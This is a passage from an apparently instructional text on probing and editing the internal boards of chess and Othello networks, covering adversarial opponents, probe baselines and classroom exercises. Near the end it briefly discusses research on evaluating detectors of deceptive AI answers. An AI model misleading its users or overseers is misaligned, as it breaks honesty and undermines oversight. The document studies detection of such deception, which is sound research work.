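The unedited network fails mainly because it moves the deleted piece, so an edit could score well just by suppressing that piece's moves. This makes the test less demanding than the Othello one, which requires predicting the full list of legal moves. The last column shows that the edit does more than suppress moves, since at least 6.6% of the 16-layer network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only with the piece gone, such as moving another piece to the vacated square. For most of the other moves, the test can't show whether the edit changed the network's internal board or only suppressed the piece's moves.

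After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the other pawns also became less clear in the probe's output. Choosing the best edit strength for each position raised the success rate to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because it requires trying each strength and checking the resulting moves.

When only one layer of the smaller network was edited, the success rate rose from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth, then fell to 42.5% at the eighth, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. (The paper's text calls the fifth layer "layer 4", but its table counts from one.) So the board that a probe reads at the last layer may have almost no influence left on the move.

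### Networks that receive the board

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, and Maia-2, which predicts human moves, both receive the current position as input, so probing them for piece locations is pointless. Students can probe them for future moves or chess concepts instead.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's move-choosing network without the engine's usual search through possible continuations. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and keeps a separate activation for each square. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

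In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activation on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

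They also trained a probe to find the landing square of that third move, $t_3$, from the landing square of the first, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe compares the first move's landing square with every other square and picks the best match. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a randomised network.

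The patching results make this stronger evidence than the probe alone, but they come from difficult puzzles in which Leela had found the right continuation. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several continuations, which is what chess players usually mean by search. Running all their experiments takes about a day on a fast graphics card, so a class would have to choose one.

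In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's attention and MLP layers with sparse dictionaries to trace how it evaluates a move. In one position, Leela gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that gave too much weight to defending against a pawn on g2.

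Maia-2 also receives a rating for each player and predicts the move a player of that strength would make. In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues asked whether a low rating removes chess knowledge from the activations or changes how the network uses it. They chose positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, then trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as whether an opponent threatens a particular piece.

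The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating level, and a probe trained at one level worked well at the others. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, making a separate version for each concept. On new positions at the lowest rating level, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining on activations from the highest level alone still gave 80.0% at the lowest.

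Weak play by Maia-2 therefore doesn't mean it lacks the information needed for a better move. But a retrained output layer is a linear probe trained to predict the best move, so its success shows that the information is available without showing that Maia-2 normally uses it. Strengthening concept-related features inside the network is a more direct test of whether Maia-2 uses the information, and it raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. All 172 concepts can also be computed from the current board, which is Maia-2's input, so students repeating the work should probe a randomised network as well.

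### Forcing illegal moves

If errors were independent, a network that predicts legal moves 99.8% of the time would still make at least one illegal move in about 13% of games in which it plays 70 moves. An opponent that looks for its weaknesses can make it fail much more often.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal game. One counterexample is enough to disprove soundness, so they built opponents that search for one. The opponent plays White and always moves legally, while the network plays Black. They compared five ways of choosing White's move:

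- **Illegal-move attack:** maximise the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply.
- **Board attack:** maximise the error of a linear board probe.
- **Detour attack:** play the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability.
- **Random play:** choose any legal move.
- **Self-play:** play the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability.

The 24 networks each have 12 layers and 86 million weights. Their training data came from three sets of random games and three sets of stronger human or computer games. Some networks learned to predict the next token, and others learned to spread probability evenly over all legal moves. Half of each group also learned to report the board through a linear probe during training.

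Each network faced every opponent from 1,000 openings. The results below are for next-token networks trained without the extra probe. They show the percentage of games in which the opponent forced an illegal move:

| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess, after 20 random moves | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move attack | 97.2 | about 39 | 66.7 | 86.4 |
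| Board attack | 54.1 | about 6 | 8.0 | 24.5 |
| Detour attack | 51.6 | about 7 | 16.5 | 37.4 |
| Random play | 67.3 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 49.5 |
| Self-play | 17.2 | 28.7 | 20.3 | 35.1 |

None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the large datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. More training games made every kind of network harder to attack. The Lichess network seemed robust after familiar openings, but much less so after random ones. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network gives high probability to a few sensible moves and so keeps games close to its training data.

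Many networks also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in training. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks don't use a board representation independent of game length. A simpler explanation may be that the vectors marking those late positions in the text were never trained.

They give several pieces of evidence against the board probe. The board attack was often weaker than random play, and training a network to report its board barely improved the legality of its moves. They also compared the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activation most affects the probe's loss with the direction that most affects the move predictor's loss. The two directions were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034.

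The illegal moves are the strongest evidence. If a wrong internal board caused them, most of them should be legal on the board that the probe reads. For the Lichess network under the board attack, only 19% were.

### How the edits and the attacks can both be right

When Karvonen changed the model's internal board, its moves changed too, but Balogh and Jelasity found that the board they probed had little to do with the moves. The results most likely differ because the studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had almost no effect. By then the network may already have used its board to score the moves, leaving a copy that a probe can read but the network no longer uses. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in the last two layers of their Othello network.

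The near-perpendicular directions fit this explanation. Only a final readout separates the last layer from the move scores, so perpendicular directions mean that the probed board in that layer has little direct effect on the scores. They don't show whether earlier layers used the board. An average can also hide effects that are positive in some positions and negative in others.

When a model's internal board is correct, an illegal move may come from a mistake in applying the rules. The model could represent every piece's position correctly and still move a pinned piece, exposing its king to check. The internal board would still affect the move, but the later calculation would be wrong.

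The tests also differed. Karvonen measured average success on positions from ordinary games, and 8% of the edited 16-layer network's moves were still illegal. Balogh and Jelasity searched for failures, so a network could use its internal board most of the time and still do badly in their test.

The networks and notations differ too, and neither study ran both tests on the same network. Balogh and Jelasity's code and models are public, so a student could delete a piece at each layer of one of their networks, then repeat the board attack with a probe from the layer where deletion works best. If the attack stayed weak, that would be evidence against the layer explanation. It would be safer to fit separate probes for the two players' turns, because pooling the turns with fixed colours could make the probe less accurate.

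### Training a network only to track the board

Training a network to predict moves does not directly reward it for keeping every detail of the position. *Chess-World-Model* instead trains networks to output the position itself. After each move they must output 75 labels: one for each of the 64 squares, one for whose turn it is, four for castling rights, two for en passant and four for the move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 are right.

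The benchmark compares a transformer with three recurrent networks, which update a compact internal state after each move instead of looking back over the whole list. The recurrent networks did much better at about 3 and 8 million weights. At the largest size, between 35 and 43 million, all four designs were nearly perfect on human games:

| Test games | Exact positions, largest networks |
|---|---|
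| Human games | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random games cut to human lengths | 96.60–99.03% |
| Random games at full length | 61% to about 80% |

Current designs can therefore track the chess board almost perfectly when games resemble their training data, but they still lose track of it in long, strange games. The Lichess network in the adversarial study was also more vulnerable after random openings, so students should test any chess network on random legal games as well as human ones. The benchmark doesn't show what a network trained only to predict moves would store.

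### What chess costs in class time

The probing exercise needs little compute. According to the *chess_llm_interpretability* repository, all its experiments run in less than 1 gigabyte of video memory, and training probes on the eight-layer network takes about 10 minutes on an RTX 3050, a budget graphics card. The repository includes trained probes, a notebook that walks through one probe and one edit, and code for labelling pins, attacked squares and legal destinations.

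The instructions don't specify whether the 10 minutes covers one layer or all eight, but even at 10 minutes per layer, probing every layer for both players would take less than three hours. The data preparation cuts every game to 365 characters, roughly 33 turns, so a class that wants to study long endgames has to change that limit.

Students will probably spend more time on notation and indexing than on training. A class that already knows the Othello exercises could plausibly finish the existing notebook in one session and spend a second comparing separate probes for White's and Black's turns with a single probe for both. The most useful addition would be a third session on deleting pieces at different layers, because it shows students layers where a probe works but an edit doesn't.

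The skill edits need more care because a class can't easily play 5,000 games per condition. With 100 per condition, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about six percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect the 16-layer network's improvement from 16.7% to 43.2% after random moves, but not its improvement from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games.

Othello is the better place to start because it has fewer labels and no hidden castling rights, and edits to the model's internal board work almost perfectly. Chess is worth the extra sessions if students are going on to language models, because it gives them practice at choosing which characters to probe and at studying a property such as player skill, which no program can compute exactly from the moves.

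## What an accurate probe does and does not show

A student who has read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with 99% accuracy may be tempted to say that the network has learned Othello. That could mean any of four things:

- A probe can decode the board from the activations.
- The network uses the board to choose moves.
- The network updates the board by the rules of the game.
- The network understands Othello.

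An accurate probe is direct evidence only that the board can be decoded from the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* sorts the Othello results into three levels of evidence: legal moves, a decoded board and an edited board. The edits provide evidence about whether the network uses the board, but none of the three levels settles whether it has learned the rules or understands the game.

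### How much of the board needs no flips

Even decoding needs a baseline, because part of the board is easy to predict without following the game. Garg measures this part with three summaries of the move list, none of which involves working out a flip. Each summary includes everything in the one above it. Garg trains several kinds of classifier on each summary, chooses one using separate games, and reports its accuracy with colour labels and player-relative labels:

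| Summary | What it records about a square | Colour | Player-relative | Occupied squares only, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Its location and the move number | 62% | 62% | 39% |
| Recency | Also its distance from the latest move, and whether one of the last four moves was there and who made it | 66% | 66% | 47% |
| Placement | Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how many moves ago | 80% | 81% | 64% |

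The classifier gets fewer than half the discs right from the position summary because that summary doesn't record which squares are full, so the classifier often predicts "empty" for an occupied one. The placement summary amounts to the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc. After the six-move opening, that unflipped board matches the real one on 62 of the 64 squares, all but d5 and f5. It has the right colour on e5 because that disc flipped four times and ended up white again. The errors build up as the game goes on.

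Garg calls the accuracy from a summary the floor, and the best accuracy anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The colour probes' scores depend heavily on the choice of floor. Garg's linear colour probe covers 33% of the gap above the position summary but scores −30% against the placement summary, because it is less accurate than that floor. The nonlinear colour probe drops from 72% to 45%. The linear player-relative probe drops only from 96% to 92%, so its accuracy is good evidence that the activations carry the effect of flips.

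A probe can also cover a low share of the gap because it was poorly trained. Li and colleagues had far more data than Garg, and their nonlinear colour probe was 98.3% accurate. It would cover about 91% of the gap if measured from the same placement floor, compared with 45% for Garg's probe.

### Building the baseline in class

A class can build this baseline without running Othello-GPT at all. Garg's version uses 1,000 random games and eight random positions from each, which gives 512,000 examples with one square each. A student could proceed as follows:

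1. Replay each game with the board program and save the true state of every square as the label.
2. Write a second function that computes the summary from the move list alone. It may record who moved where, but it must not call the code that flips discs.
3. Assign whole games to training, selection and testing, using the same split as for the probe.
4. Fit a linear classifier and a set of boosted decision trees, choose between them on the selection games, and score the winner once on the test games.

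The placement summary records which squares are full, so the classifier should get almost every empty square right. If its overall accuracy is far above 81%, the summary probably includes flipped discs from the board program by mistake. The second function also has to track passes, or it will assign later moves to the wrong player.

Garg notes that a summary that roughly approximated flips would raise the floor. For example, a student could add whether the opponent has since played on the same row, column or diagonal. With enough such additions, the baseline becomes a program that computes the board, and the floor reaches 100%. No baseline is therefore correct for every purpose. A student should choose the simple explanation, here that the probe reads who played where, and write it down before looking at the probe's score.

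Hewitt and Liang's earlier control tasks test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels by itself, since a probe's accuracy depends on both the representation it reads and its own capacity to learn. Garg's floor tests whether the real labels follow from something simple. A small linear probe could pass the first test and still fail the second, because an easy label doesn't require a powerful probe.

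Researchers still adapt control tasks to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

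The same control is easy to run on Othello. Students shuffle the true boards among games at the same move number, then train a probe on the shuffled labels. The probe should reach about 62% accuracy, close to the 61.8% baseline of Nanda and colleagues, because the shuffled labels preserve only what the position summary records.

### Comparing networks without a probe

Another way to avoid the problems of a trained probe is to compare the activations of different models directly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard do this with seven kinds of language model trained on Othello games (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5). They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole.

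The comparison takes the last layer's activations from two models on the same move lists, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and finds the linear map $W$ that brings them closest together:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

In the supervised version, the researchers match activations from the same move of the same game, using 1,000 games. The unsupervised version has no matched pairs. Instead, a second network is trained to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while the map is trained to make this harder. Both versions are scored by average cosine similarity on test data. Yuan and Søgaard report very similar board features across models and up to 99% accuracy in the unsupervised setting. They consider this much stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes.

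Close agreement between two networks is stronger evidence against the worry that the structure exists only in a particular trained probe. But two networks can agree closely without either containing a board. Both were trained to predict the same moves, and the last layer is one step away from those predictions. With random games, every good network should approach the same probabilities, which could make their last layers similar however they computed those probabilities. A student could repeat the comparison on middle layers, with an untrained network as a control, and on pairs of positions that have the same legal moves but different boards.

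In the study, every model trained on the full synthetic dataset made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models were trained on only 2,000 synthetic games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%, and models that had first learned ordinary language often did worse than those starting from scratch.

When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates on the full synthetic dataset rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard treat the two-move test as a measure of longer-term planning, but random games contain no plans to learn. A model that errs less than once in 1,000 moves should err only about twice in 1,000 pairs of moves, so something about the two-move setup probably differed from training.

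### Why a decodable board may be unused

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give an analogy for information that is present but unused. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples. The pond doesn't represent the word, because nothing in the pond uses the information in the ripples.

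Showing that a network uses its internal board takes more than an accurate probe. It requires evidence that the board affects the network's moves. By a standard definition in the philosophy of science, one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. The edits to Othello-GPT come close to meeting this definition, because changing one disc on the internal board usually produces the legal moves for the altered board. Holding everything else fixed is harder, as Baldwin found when an edit to A1 also changed B2. Still, the case that the synthetic model uses its board is strong.

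### One network, two sets of rules

Students cannot separate the board from the rules in a network trained on one game, because the same rules produce every board. *MetaOthello* separates them by training one network on two games at once. In one of its variants, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the result differs from standard Othello only when the move traps at least three discs in a line. After that, the same list of moves leads to a different board in each game.

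Probes fitted to one game can also edit the internal board in the other, so the two games apparently share most of their board representation. The probe directions for the two games differ most on squares whose state often differs between the games. By the last layer, how often a square's state differs explains 95% of the variation in how much its directions differ.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network that selects the rules. They found a short path from the MLP in layer 4 to one attention head and the MLP in layer 5. To test it, they took move lists that were legal in both games and looked at next moves that were legal in only one. Of the probability the model gave to those moves, 48% went to the ones legal in standard Othello. Pushing the path's activations in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to another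 head in layer 5 had no effect.

Adding a direction for the game's identity at layer 5 shifted the predicted moves towards the variant. But it hardly changed how well a probe could read the variant's board, even on squares where the two boards differed. An accurate board probe would therefore have missed the change in rules. The network's moves depend on both the internal board and separate information about which game is in progress.

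Disabling the path did little harm overall. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A problem that affects only the few positions where the rules matter would barely change average legality.

A second variant removes trapped discs and lets a player place a disc next to any of their own. Of 20 million random games under these rules, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network move lists that were legal in both games, a probe read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. The network effectively treated the lists as standard Othello, which makes sense because the variant so rarely produces such lists. The variant's low score reflects how rarely its board would be useful in training, not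 an inability to represent it.

These results show that one network can apply different rules to a largely shared board. They don't show how it carries out the flips, and the study covers only equal mixtures of two games in networks of one size.

### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues test whether the activations show when a move breaks the rules. They insert three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that traps no opposing discs, and a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the trained network separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of illegal move.

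Moves to occupied squares were the kind of illegal move that the probes separated least well from legal moves, even though a program could catch them all without a board. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the four centre squares, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier token, and the program would only have to look for repeats. One possible reason for the probes' poor result is that no game in training repeats a token, so marking repeats would not help the network.

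By contrast, their detector based on the distance between successive activations needs no labels. It compares these distances over four moves on either side of a suspected violation, after adjusting for what is normal at that stage of the game. It ranks a move that traps no discs above a legal move about 76% of the time, but a move to an occupied square only about 60% of the time.

This evidence concerns decoding legality rather than the contents of a square. Training rewards the network for predicting legal moves, so one would expect some trace of legality in its activations. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and leave it to later work to test whether editing the activations makes the network break a chosen rule.

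### Two routes to the same board

A more demanding test uses different games that reach the same position. In standard Othello notation, f5, d6, c3, d3, c4 and f5, d6, c4, d3, c3 lead to the same board, with White to move. A network that based its predictions only on a correct internal board would predict the same moves after both sequences.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turn this into a pair of tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They treat a game as a finite automaton, which is a finite set of states plus a rule for moving between them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of further moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

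A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model tracks the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until every column is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The rate is more informative in Othello, where the legal squares change on every turn, but a model could still score well without tracking the board.

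In the compression test, the researchers take two move lists that reach the same board. They sample 30 complete continuations from the network after one list, and check that it gives every move in them more than a 1% probability after the other. A single failure fails the pair. In the distinction test, they take two different boards and look for continuations that are legal from only one. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it makes. The results for the networks of Li and colleagues were:

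| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model passes easily, while the championship model scores zero on compression. But the 1% threshold is harder for the championship model to meet, because strong players avoid many legal moves and a network trained on their games should give those moves low probabilities. The order of earlier moves may also reflect the players' style, in which case a good predictor shouldn't make identical predictions after two move lists that lead to the same board. The zero therefore doesn't prove that the championship model has no internal board.

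The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only whether moves are legal. As the model plays a game, the test randomly replaces some of its moves with different legal ones, called detours. Without detours, both models completed every game legally. When 10% of moves were replaced, the synthetic model still completed 97% of games legally, but the championship model completed only 5%.

The championship model finished only 66% of games when each move had even a 1% chance of being a detour from the model's preferred move. At that detour rate, about 55% of 60-move games would contain no detour, so the model probably finished only about a quarter of the games that did contain one. Its preferred moves seem to keep it in familiar positions, so students who want to test a network should interrupt its play as well as let it continue from its own moves.

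Vafa and colleagues also tested a probe outside games, on transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were possible, and a linear probe read the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. That accuracy did not mean that the networks treated two routes to the same intersection alike. Compression scores, which measure this, were between 0.05 and 0.50. A map reconstructed from one network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets.

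### What a network learns next

The synthetic model does well on these tests in the game it was trained to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something new. They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a trained network on a small sample of these labels. They repeat this many times and compare the network's guesses on other move lists. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two lists that reach the same board, and often different labels to lists that reach different boards.

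On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and a transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71. The trained one was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Four other kinds of network also fell well short of perfect scores. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't rely on the board in new tasks.

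The method depends only on whether two boards are equal, so colour labels and player-relative labels give the same result. This is an advantage over a probe because researchers don't have to guess how the network stores the board.

The low score for telling boards apart is fairly weak evidence against an internal board. A network that stores each square along its own direction would naturally give similar answers for boards that differ on only two or three squares, but random labels require it to separate them completely. The score for treating the same board alike is stronger evidence, since a network that relied on the board alone should do very well there. But an activation can carry the history of the game as well as the board, and further training may use either. These networks also predicted legal moves only about 90% of the time, much less than Othello-GPT, so the experiment is worth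 repeating on Othello-GPT itself.

The researchers propose that the networks group boards by their legal moves. After further training to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. They also gave more similar labels to pairs of different boards with the same legal moves than to other pairs. This fits the idea that a network tracks only as much of the board as its task requires. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, so a student should compare pairs that differ on the same number of squares.

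### Two readings of the local rules

People who agree that Othello-GPT assembles its board from many local rules still disagree about what this means. Vafa and colleagues cite the evidence from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* in arguing that a collection of shortcuts that works for one task is the opposite of a world model. They reason that a real model of the game would carry over to other questions about the board.

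On the other reading, only the board matters, however the network computes it. *MetaOthello* defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. Any accurate enough board meets this definition, whether one compact procedure or 1,000 local rules produced it. Since the network can't replay a game move by move, applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best method it has. If so, it would be unfair to judge the network worse for not working like a short program.

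The second reading fits the synthetic model's edits and compression score better, partly because the definition doesn't require the network to update the board in any particular way. The evidence that the network "updates the board by the rules" is strong if that means the internal board is correct after almost every move, but nobody has found a single general procedure for flipping discs, which a stricter meaning would require.

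A model that uses a collection of local rules should be least accurate on rare patterns, such as a move that traps five discs in one line, while a model that uses a general procedure should handle long and short lines about equally well. A student could sort the flips in a set of random games by direction and length, then compare probe accuracy on common and rare flips at the same move number. This would take many games, because the patterns of interest are rare.

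### From a board to understanding

Some readers have drawn conclusions that go beyond what the experiments show. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". He connected this with a qualified kind of understanding, while acknowledging that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) grants that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, but argues that this leaves open the important question of whether the model can build a new representation from new information. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about which places connect and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections in a different network of six places. One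 system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map. No question about the old map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

A system that can apply a structure it already has may be unable to acquire a new one. Wu distinguishes five achievements: tracking something across different presentations, applying a structure one already has, acquiring a structure from a full description, acquiring one from observations, and keeping it for later use. The edits to Othello-GPT are evidence of the second. The network and its training procedure together did produce the internal board from lists of moves, but this doesn't show that the finished network could work out the rules of a new game from examples.

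The argument is sound, but it shows only that one ability doesn't guarantee another, not that Othello-GPT lacks the second. Wu also accepts that Ng never claimed the trained network could discover new games. The distinction is still useful for judging other results. The mixed network in *MetaOthello* can identify from the moves which of two games is in progress, but it was choosing between the rules of games it had trained on. The random-label experiments come closer to testing acquisition, and the networks did poorly on them.

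*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as a worked example of understanding and argues that such a system can learn an internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board is much better than the evidence for the rules. Researchers label the boards for a probe with their own program, which updates the board according to the game's rules. The probe would be just as accurate if the network reached the same boards in some other way.

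A student can avoid most of this dispute by naming the ability. For example, others can check the claim that the network predicts the legal moves after someone edits its internal board. If the student writes only that the network "understands Othello", readers have to guess which of Wu's five achievements that includes.

### What carries over to language models

Nanda regards the Othello results as proof that a network trained to predict the next token can form a world model, but as only weak evidence that large language models do so in practice. Othello has one exact state, which is all the network needs for the task. The network seems to use about 128 of its 512 dimensions to represent that state, and was probably larger than the task required. A language model has far more to represent in the space it has, so it should form a large internal model only where that improves its predictions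 enough to justify the space.

A language model may answer some questions about a chess game with methods that take less computation than keeping a board. To find where a piece is, for example, it could look up the last move that mentioned that piece. Nanda expects that any world model in a language model would be one mechanism among many. If so, it would be easy to find prompts where the model's answer contradicts its internal state, and such failures wouldn't prove that the state was absent.

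The baseline from move summaries carries over more easily. Garg applied the same idea to published probes on Llama-2 language models, using only short strings of characters or words from the input as the summary. For places, the figures are the share of variation in the coordinates that each method explains, and the two probe results are for a smaller and a larger model. The other figures are accuracies:

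| What the probe predicts | From the text alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 49% | 97% |
| A user's age group, from a conversation | 98% | 98% |
| A user's gender, from a conversation | 92% | 94% |

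The probes for world places and for the truth of translations recover much more than can be read from the text itself, but the New York probes don't, perhaps because many place names contain a borough or a number. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations for the age and gender probes while playing users with those attributes, so the answer is often obvious from the wording. A high score on those probes therefore doesn't show whether the model represents its user.

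The table also shows how much the test data matter. When Garg trained and tested a text-only classifier on the number comparisons, it was right at least 97% of the time. Only testing on a different kind of statement distinguished the probe from a classifier that relies on wording. An Othello class could try a similar test by training a probe on random games and testing it on human ones.

Students lose the board program when they move beyond Othello. With a language model, the highest possible score is usually unknown, and sometimes the labels are too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false answer might be a mistake, a role the model is playing, or an attempt to mislead, and telling these apart may require the detector the researcher is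 trying to test. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds useful but insufficient by themselves.

An instructor can reproduce some of this difficulty with Othello by withholding the board program. Half the class gets correct player-relative labels, and the other half gets labels from the unflipped board, which have the wrong owner for many of the discs. Each group trains a probe and tries to convince the other that its labels describe what the network represents. The groups can compare baselines, edit the activations and argue about the results before the instructor releases the program for them to check.
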